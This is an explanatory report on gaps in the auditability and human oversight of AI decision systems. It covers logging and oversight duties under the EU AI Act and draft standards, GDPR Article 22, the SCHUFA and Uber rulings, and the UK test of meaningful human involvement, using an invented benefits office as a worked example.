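# Gaps in the auditability and human oversight of AI systems: how they are found and what governance frameworks require

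## What auditability and human oversight mean as requirements

Laws, technical standards and professional guidance increasingly require auditability and human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a benefit, whose account a company closes, or which patient a doctor sees first. A system is auditable if an authorised outsider can use records and access to the system to check what it did and whether it met its requirements. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and have the knowledge, time, authority and means to correct or stop it. In practice the two go together, because an organisation that claims to oversee its system will eventually have to prove that it does.

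Requests for proof of human oversight often concern a single case. If an organisation says that a person reviews every decision its AI system proposes, a regulator or court may pick one decision and ask what the system received, what it produced, who looked at it and what changed afterwards. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, describes a hypothetical firm that uses an AI tool to rank customer complaints, some of them about safety. When a reviewer asks why one complaint got low priority, the firm can hand over an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the complaint to the tool's output, to any human review and to the final routing.

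Uber faced a similar difficulty in a real court. It had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers asked for the data behind the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, Uber claimed that members of its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand after a fraud signal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could point to no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that on 4 April 2023 the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence and treated the reviews as a symbolic act. The court also held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The defence failed because Uber had not shown that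 the reviews were substantive, which does not establish that nobody in Kraków looked at the cases.

### An invented example: the benefits office

In an invented benefits office, a model scans current claims and flags those for which it recommends stopping payment. The office requires a caseworker to review each flag before the decision letter goes out. The case ledger, which lists closed cases, shows 12,000 flagged cases closed in a quarter of 60 working days, or 200 a day. Eight caseworkers each have one hour a day for these reviews, so together they have 480 hours in the quarter.

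Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the office is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. The provider is the body that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

A claimant whose payments have stopped writes to ask whether anyone read her file. The office cannot answer her by quoting its rule.

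### Logs, audit trails and oversight records

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. The office's log might hold the time the model processed a claim, the score it produced and the version of the model in use. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets an outsider follow a case from input to final decision. The office's audit trail would also include the claimant's income documents, the caseworker's entry and the letter, all linked by a case number. The oversight record is the part of the audit trail that shows who reviewed an AI output, what they saw, what they decided and why.

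Official usage is looser. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. One of its definitions of *audit trail* is nearly the same: a record of who accessed a system and what they did there. Another is stricter and requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from inception to result. A log with no missing lines can fail to meet that requirement if the caseworker's reasons were recorded only in an email or not at all.

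*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, with which it is easily confused. It defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use, and explainability as the effort to make those processes understandable to people. Auditability is the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The benefits office could publish a full description of its model and list on its screens the factors that raised each claimant's score, and a claimant still could not find out whether a caseworker had opened her documents. An outsider can check the process around an opaque model quite well, provided the office keeps the inputs, outputs, versions and reviews. Verma and colleagues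 still count transparency and explainability as important contributors to auditability, and an auditor who has to judge whether a score was justified, not just what it was, will badly need an explanation.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a rival notion, reviewability, drawn from English administrative law. Courts applying that law mostly examine whether an official reached a decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but it requires officials to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and it forbids them to hand the whole decision to someone else. When an official uses a model, a judge can check much of this without understanding how the model works, by looking at who chose the factors, which data the developers trained it on, what information about the claimant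 was entered and what the official did with the result. Reviewability therefore requires records of the whole process, from commissioning and procurement through model building and daily use to later investigation.

Cobbe and colleagues object to the research effort spent on explaining models because the trouble so often starts elsewhere, for instance in the purpose an organisation chose or in an assumption nobody examined. They also describe an "unwitting opacity": staff fail to record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. Recording everything is no cure, since a mass of material can hide what matters. Their test of useful information has four parts:

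- It is relevant to the people who are owed an account.
- It is accurate, which includes being complete and representative.
- It is proportionate to the scrutiny that is likely.
- Those people can understand it.

Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as an alternative conception of auditability and then merge the two. The merger makes sense for someone looking for gaps, but it hides a real difference. The benefits office could pass an audit against a fixed standard even if it was wrong from the start to use the model to stop payments rather than to pick out claims that merited a phone call. A reviewability approach would require a record of that choice, but it would also mean keeping more records and arguing more about which of them matter.

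### When a person counts as an overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, gives a working definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, in that an organisation has to assign the role, train people for it and give it a place in its structure. They measure effectiveness by how far oversight makes harm less likely and less severe.

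Each of the conditions can fail while the others hold. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. It set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS gives this as an example of oversight without authority. The benefits office might have the opposite problem, with caseworkers who are allowed to reject any flag but lack the time to find a reason to. A reviewer with both time and authority can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An empty review is one recorded as done even though the reviewer did not, or could not, judge the case.

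The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists things an organisation can check for, including realistic time for review, recorded overrides and an explicit right to halt the system. It proposes that organisations track how often reviewers override the system. This is usually measured by the override rate, the share of reviewed AI outputs that the reviewer changed or rejected. It also proposes planting simulated anomalies, such as seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong AI output placed in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should stay out of production until someone has dealt with the risks.

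### Approval, monitoring and later review

"Human review" can refer to quite different roles in a decision process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify these roles by how the person causally affects the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can stop or change them. Someone who reviews decisions after they have taken effect can improve later ones, and perhaps arrange repair, but cannot prevent harm already done.

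| Form of involvement | What it would look like in the benefits office | If the person does nothing | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | A caseworker must release every letter | No letter goes out | Becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Letters go out by default; a caseworker watches and can stop one | The letter goes out | Vigilance decays |
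| Review afterwards | A team leader reads a sample of closed cases | The letter has already gone | Harm to an individual comes to light late |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists these weaknesses, though its "over the loop" category combines reviewing aggregate results with setting objectives.

The form a review belongs to depends on whether the reviewer can still stop a wrong output before it takes effect, not on how much time has passed. If the office held its letters until Friday and a caseworker checked the whole batch that afternoon, she could still stop a wrong one, so Baum and Laux would class her with people who intervene in real time. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) give feedback on an AI system's answers by reading transcripts of its chats with students, so however promptly they read, they cannot change an answer before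 the student sees it.

Sources disagree somewhat about which form of oversight protects people best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest. Baum and Laux rate it lower because a person who must approve every case can be fully in the loop yet provide no oversight if they click "approve" without judging. In their view, a well-prepared monitor with real power to intervene may do more good. They also define oversight as a corrective role outside the chain of decision, so a caseworker who releases letters is not an overseer, because she is part of the process she is supposed to check. The EDPS definition is less strict and would count her as an overseer if she evaluates the output and can intervene.

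The practical point holds even if the definition is too narrow. A caseworker who both completes the decision and checks the model has a compromised view of the model, so Baum and Laux recommend having someone independent oversee her. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of such an arrangement: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. At the benefits office, eight caseworkers carry out real-time oversight, but the rule about reviewing flags does not provide for the other two layers.

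### The auditor's three layers

Auditors of company accounts dealt with unproven controls long before AI. In auditing, a control is any arrangement meant to prevent or detect an error. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, treats as separate questions whether a control would work if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed, and whether such people do operate it that way. An August 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a legal information site, applies the same thinking to AI and distinguishes the control as stated, the control as operated and the evidence that it operated.

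At the benefits office, the stated control is the rulebook's sentence about reviewing each flag. The operated control is what happens in the eight caseworkers' hour: which documents they open, whether the screen lets them reject a flag, and how a manager reacts when they do. The evidence is what remains on file afterwards. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a reviewer who can technically reject any output but has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day, which makes the operated control nearly worthless even though the stated one is accurate. The layers can also diverge over time. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes tools that companies introduce as decision support but whose output becomes the decision in practice because staff defer to it, while the original approval stays valid on paper.

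The PCAOB's standard ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. If all eight caseworkers say that they read every file, an auditor learns little, and would learn much more by repeating the review on some of the files. The standard also requires less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

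A financial control can be effective without operating every time, because the auditor is concerned with material misstatement in the accounts as a whole. This allowance transfers badly to decisions about people. The benefits office has promised to review each flag, so a low failure rate does not excuse missing the review of a particular claimant's flag.

### Two kinds of gap

Comparing the layers reveals two kinds of gap. An oversight gap is a difference between the human oversight required and the oversight that took place or could have taken place. It occurs when the operated control falls short of the stated one, or when the stated control was too weak to meet the law from the start. An auditability gap occurs between the operated control and the evidence, when a system's records are not enough to check a requirement or answer a question about the system. Some auditability gaps don't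 involve reviewers, such as when nobody can establish which version of the model scored a claim in March.

Either gap can occur without the other. Suppose the office's system stores every input for a claim, the score, the model version, and the times at which a caseworker opened the case and pressed "confirm". An outsider can trace the whole case, so it is auditable. But the records show that she pressed "confirm" four seconds after opening the case, without opening the claimant's documents, so she did not meaningfully review the claim.

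Suppose another office runs the same model but stores only the word "confirmed". A caseworker there reads the bank statements, phones the claimant, concludes that the flag is correct and confirms it. The claimant has had real oversight, but six months later nobody can show it. This problem is especially likely when a careful reviewer agrees with the system. Baum and Laux observe that when people monitor a system and deliberately leave it alone, their vigilance makes no causal difference to the output. Rejecting a flag at least changes the decision, but confirming one after half an hour's work produces the same letter as confirming it at a glance.

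The two gaps also need different remedies. Better records close an auditability gap, but an oversight gap requires giving reviewers time, training or authority, or changing the workflow, and more logging will not fix it. An auditability gap can hide an oversight gap entirely, so an examiner who finds records missing cannot assume the reviews were done properly. The benefits office's ledger shows that it closed 12,000 cases, but it is not evidence that anyone judged them.

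## What the EU AI Act and its technical standards require

The EU AI Act divides the work of producing such evidence between provider and deployer. The provider must build a system that can record events and that people can oversee (Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19). The deployer must put competent people in charge of it, monitor how it runs and keep its logs (Article 26). These articles apply only to high-risk systems. The benefits office's model is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke public assistance benefits.

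A provider can argue that a system on this list poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk category, but it must document that assessment before marketing the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept this requirement. The documented assessment is a good starting point for checking a claim that these articles do not apply to a listed system.

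### When the duties start

None of the five articles applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. A missing log in 2026 is therefore not a breach of Article 12, though other laws may already require the record.

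If a system was on the market or in service before the start date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits office therefore has until then if it keeps its present model unchanged, while a private lender with an equally old and unchanged model might never come under these articles. Under the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so even a copy the lender buys in 2029 can be exempt if that first unit was on the market before the start date.

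The Omnibus did not amend Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26 themselves. It did change some provisions around them:

- For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. That range includes the provider's logging and oversight duties but not Article 26. The Commission has to specify the cases by 2 August 2027.
- Machinery leaves the direct reach of these articles. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
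- Article 4, on AI literacy, now requires organisations to support their staff's learning without guaranteeing any individual's level of knowledge. The separate duty in Article 26 to choose competent overseers stands, so a deployer cannot use the softer Article 4 to excuse an untrained reviewer.
- The Commission's guidelines on applying the Act must cover Article 26 along with Articles 8 to 15.

### Article 12: the ability to record

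Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The provider must build in the capability to log, so on a literal reading the system complies even if a deployer later switches logging off. The deployer would then risk breaching Article 26, which requires it to follow the provider's instructions, so a careful provider will state in them that logging must stay on.

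For most systems the article prescribes no fields. It requires logging that captures events relevant to three purposes:

- **Spotting risks and substantial modifications.** The risks are those to health, safety or fundamental rights. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
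- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider has to keep collecting data on how its system performs once customers use it.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** Article 26(5) requires the deployer to watch the system's operation, and the logs should make that possible.

In the benefits office, a log with the time, model version and score for each claim would help with all of these. If the number of flags doubled on the day of an update, the office could see it, and the provider could check whether other offices had the same problem.

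How much detail a log needs depends on the "level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, which a draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, attempts to specify. The draft was published for comment as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies writing the Act's technical standards. It describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that description without containing anything about the caseworker, so an adequate oversight record needs more than an Article 12 log.

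To show that it has met Article 12, a provider needs a list of the events its system logs, with the purpose of each and the reasons for leaving others out. It also needs a log export from a running system that contains those events, because the list shows only what the provider meant to record.

### Article 12(3): the list for biometric identification

Article 12(3) does prescribe minimum contents, but only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. These are remote biometric identification systems, which compare people's faces or other biometric data with a reference database to find out who they are, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Suppose a police force compares faces from a station camera with a watchlist. The system's logging must at least be able to record:

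- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database, here the watchlist
- the input data that led to a match, here the image of the face
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item depends on Article 14(5), which forbids the deployer to act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, keeps an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. Article 12(3) has no matching exception, so the police system must still be able to record who verified a match, although a force exempt from double verification may have only one name to enter.

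A log with all these entries can still lack information an investigator needs. The list covers only inputs that led to a match, so an investigator who wants to know why the system missed a wanted person may find no image to examine. It requires the verifiers' identities but not what they looked at or why they agreed. Two officers could confirm a match within a second of each other, and the log would still hold both names. A "use" is also not necessarily a single search. prEN 18229-1 defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera that runs all day could have one start time and one end time.

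Article 12(3) applies only to some high-risk systems, although people often read it as a minimum for all of them. The benefits model has no reference database of faces, and neither the duty to log verifiers nor the two-person check applies to it, so an auditor would be wrong to report their absence as a breach. The office may still choose to log its reviewers' identities, and probably should, but Article 12(3) does not require it.

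The Act does not require logs to be tamper-proof. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention tamper-proofing, cryptographic hashes or write-once storage. The nearest provision is Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Protecting the logs may be a sensible part of meeting that requirement, but the article does not mention logs. An employee who edits an entry through an ordinary account would also be hard to describe as an unauthorised third party.

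The draft standards address log protection more directly than Article 12 does. The international draft on logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires organisations to identify the measures needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of logs, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". If staff can edit the benefits office's logs without trace, an auditor has good reason to distrust the logs as evidence, but she cannot cite Article 12 as a ban on editable logs.

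### Article 13: instructions for reading the logs

A log is of little use to a deployer who cannot access it or does not know what its fields mean. Article 13 requires the provider to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. Where relevant, the instructions must describe the mechanisms that let the deployer collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also set out the human oversight measures, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

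The words "where relevant" give the provider some discretion, but they seem unlikely to excuse failing to explain logs that the deployer must keep and use. The evidence is a dated copy of the instructions for the version in use, with each log field explained. A quick check is to ask someone to interpret one line of the log using the instructions. If the line reads "score 0.81, status 4" and the instructions do not explain status 4, the office cannot interpret its own log.

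### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify what evidence would show that they can, so the right-hand column of this table gives reasonable examples for the benefits model.

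| What the system must enable an overseer to do | Evidence that the provider could offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of claim, and a report that brings out unusual patterns |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes realistic wrong flags, with results from trials with caseworkers |
| Interpret the output correctly | A guide to the scores, and a trial in which caseworkers explain what a given score means |
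| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A demonstration in which a caseworker rejects a flag and the claimant's payment continues |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A stop test in which new flags cease and no letter goes out by default |

Article 14 is about what overseers can do, so a provider may satisfy it even if a particular caseworker never uses the reject button. As the second row shows, the system has to help the caseworker stay aware that she may rely on it too much, but the article sets no limit on how often she does so.

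Article 14 also does not require anyone to approve each output of the benefits model. The only case-by-case check it requires is for biometric identification. The office's promise to review every flag comes from its own rulebook, unless the provider's instructions include such a review among the oversight measures. In that case, skipping a review is a problem under Article 26 as well as under the office's own rule.

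### Articles 19 and 26: keeping the logs

Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep the system's automatically generated logs to the extent that the logs are under their control. Each must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

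Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and deployers may need to keep them longer. Suppose the model flags a claim on 10 January and the office deletes the log entry on 10 July. The claimant appeals in September, and nobody can establish which version of the model scored her. If the law lets claimants appeal that late, the office will struggle to argue that six months was appropriate for a system that helps to stop benefits.

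The phrase about control can also leave it unclear who must keep which logs. If the benefits model runs on the provider's servers, the office may hold little more than the score on the caseworker's screen, leaving the provider responsible for most of the logs. Each may assume that the other is keeping a particular file. A contract or data map can identify who holds each log, but it doesn't prove that the logs survive. To verify that, an examiner needs to see the retention settings and a successful retrieval of an entry near the end of its retention period.

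### Article 26: the deployer's people and monitoring

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources, so the Act does not set a number of reviewers or a time per case.

Some of the evidence is personnel paperwork: named appointments, training records that cover this particular system, and written authority to reject flags and have the system stopped. Support is harder to document, and the Act does not define it, but it surely includes time. The benefits office's review hours allow an average of 2.4 minutes per flag. That figure doesn't by itself prove a breach, because some flags may be simple, but the office should be able to explain why 2.4 minutes is enough to judge a claimant's file. If it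 has never calculated the figure, its training certificates are rather weak evidence of compliance.

The deployer must also monitor the system's operation according to the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products, including AI systems). It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

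A series of dated reports is better evidence of monitoring than a dashboard that nobody reads, provided the reports show who examined the figures, what looked wrong and what the office did about it. For example, if caseworkers complained in March that the model was flagging claimants just for changing banks, the file should show whether anyone investigated and whether anyone told the provider.

### What the one cited standard covers

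The Act's articles leave much open, including which events are relevant and how much oversight is proportionate. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. They are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the Act. Under the Commission's request to the standards bodies, that presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, covers.

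The Commission's citation of the standard EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox dated 2 December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. It specifies a quality management system for providers, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to control its own work. Article 17 requires such a system, and a provider that implements the standard is presumed to meet that requirement.

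The presumption does not extend to Articles 12 and 14. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one part of a broader suite, and Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists logging and human oversight among the subjects of the parallel standards with which the draft had to align. An EN 18286 certificate from the benefits model's supplier gives the office some assurance that the supplier manages its work in an orderly way. It does not establish that the model logs the right events or that a caseworker can stop the model, and it does not cover how the office assigns its own reviewers.

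The missing standards also affect whether some manufacturers need an outside assessor. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer go without one if it applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system can use that route only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, including logging and oversight.

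The following table gives the status of the three other relevant documents. Its sources are the catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1; *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for the oversight draft from DIN, the German standards body; and, for the progress of the international standard, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN's project page for ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists that standard's European version as a final draft.

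| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in AI systems generally | Final draft, reached by June 2026 | None |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under Article 12 | Draft out for comment from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 | None |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under Article 14 | Draft published on 7 August 2026; German comment period closed on 7 October | None |

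If the timetable for prEN 18229-1 holds, providers will have about six months between its publication and the December 2027 date.

### What the draft standards on logging add

ISO/IEC 24970 provides a general method for logging, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adds the parts specific to the Act. The public preview of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 ends early in Clause 6.2. Readers who have not bought the draft can see only the headings of Clauses 7 to 9, which cover triggers, contents and storage.

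In the readable part of the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, an identifier for its source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. A user override is one example of an event type. People can also write entries by hand, as when a reviewer annotates a case, which makes the draft broader than Article 12, which covers automatic logs. A caseworker's typed note could therefore be part of a log under the draft, but the six-month duty to keep automatically generated logs might not apply to it.

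The choice of events to log must be based on risk, and the technical documentation must justify the selection criteria. Where applicable, it must also specify how the system interacts with human controllers, how accurate its timestamps are and what happens when the log's memory is full. This documentation is worth requesting from a supplier because it shows whether anyone considered the failures that leave gaps in a log.

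The headings of Clause 7 group the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs and user requests, and automated monitoring includes model drift, a change in a model's behaviour or accuracy over time. Human oversight has a single heading with no subdivisions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, describes the human oversight trigger as interventions by users or operators. Its description of the log's contents is mainly about errors and how the system handled them, but also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities.

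If the final text follows that description, rejecting a flag would create a log entry but confirming one might not, because the caseworker would not have intervened. The benefits office would then have the least information on record about the reviews that stopped someone's payments. The definition of an event in prEN 18229-1 may offer a remedy, since it includes an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, a provider could log an event when a letter goes out without a completed review.

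prEN 18229-1 also links the depth of logging to the harm at stake. The provider has to examine the hazardous situations it has identified and apply extra requirements according to their characteristics. If any of the harm is irreversible, it must keep logs for long enough that someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a claimant who lost her home after her payments stopped, that could be well over six months. The free sample breaks off at this point, inside the table of traceability levels. The remaining clauses appear only as headings, among them continual reassessment of which events to log, storage and retention, and events that help deployers monitor the system. The section on biometric identification has a heading for each of the four items in Article 12(3).

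### What the draft standard on oversight adds

Only the table of contents of prEN 18229-3 is freely available, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its headings do not show whether a clause sets a requirement or gives advice, or what result a test must reach.

Still, some of the draft's headings go beyond the wording of Article 14. One covers "Testing for automation bias", whereas the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Others cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. In the benefits office, a caseworker might be able to reject a flag before the letter goes out but be unable to restore a payment that has already stopped, and a provider that tested only the reject button would miss this.

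The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings is specifically for approval before each decision, which is how the benefits office works, so the office's supplier cannot yet tell from the contents list which clause would govern the caseworkers' reviews. The contents list is clearer on biometric identification, with headings for technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed identifications, reviewer independence, reviewer competence, and documentation. A clause on independence could address the two officers who confirm a match within a second of each other.

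Both European drafts are mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. They may help the benefits office decide what to demand from its supplier, but they are not primarily standards for how a deployer should staff and run its own reviews under Article 26.

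## What other laws and frameworks require

The AI Act's oversight articles do not apply yet, but data protection law in the European Union, the UK and, for many companies, California already has rules on automated decisions. An organisation is exempt from these rules if its staff judge each case. If it turns out that staff did not really judge the cases, the rules applied all along, and the organisation has probably broken some of them because it thought it was exempt.

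### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

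Stopping someone's benefit payments has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the decision is "solely" automated. It does not apply if the benefits office's caseworkers judge the flags themselves. If they only press "confirm", the office needs a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants' interests. It may never have checked whether such a law exists.

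Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the European and British guidance in 2019 and added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation.

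Under the guidelines, an organisation's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, should state how much human involvement there is in the process and at what stage. The guidelines do not prescribe a record for each case. However, Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles. Without some record of a caseworker judging a claim, it is hard to see how the benefits office could demonstrate that she did.

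According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), monitoring reports need to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because the GDPR may treat their decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone is not enough, since every flag a caseworker confirmed in a week might have been correct.

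### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 can apply before the output reaches the person who is supposed to review it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained in broad terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions.

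The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's action counted as a decision. They would have to ask the bank to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

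Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee signs the refusal letter. An auditor has to find out how often the score determines the result at the organisation that receives it. In the benefits office, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision if nearly every flag led to a stopped payment.

The court did not set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, or say whether its ruling covers a lender that carefully examines each file but still almost always follows the score. The office could reply that its caseworkers reach the same conclusion independently, but it would need records of their reasoning to be convincing.

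In a later judgment (C-203/22, February 2025), the same court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A general description of the model is not enough, so an organisation that has discarded the inputs or has no record of which version it used may be unable to answer.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

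The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An auditor reviewing a UK decision from January 2026 must therefore use the old Article 22.

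Under Article 22A of the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability or health. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) sets a parallel test for police and other law enforcement authorities, but under it a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse.

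The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. UK organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. To use such data in a solely automated decision, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also have a legal basis or be necessary for a contract. If a British benefits office used medical certificates to decide claims, an empty human review could make its decisions unlawful, rather than just leave some safeguards missing.

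The regulator fills in the test in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
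- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

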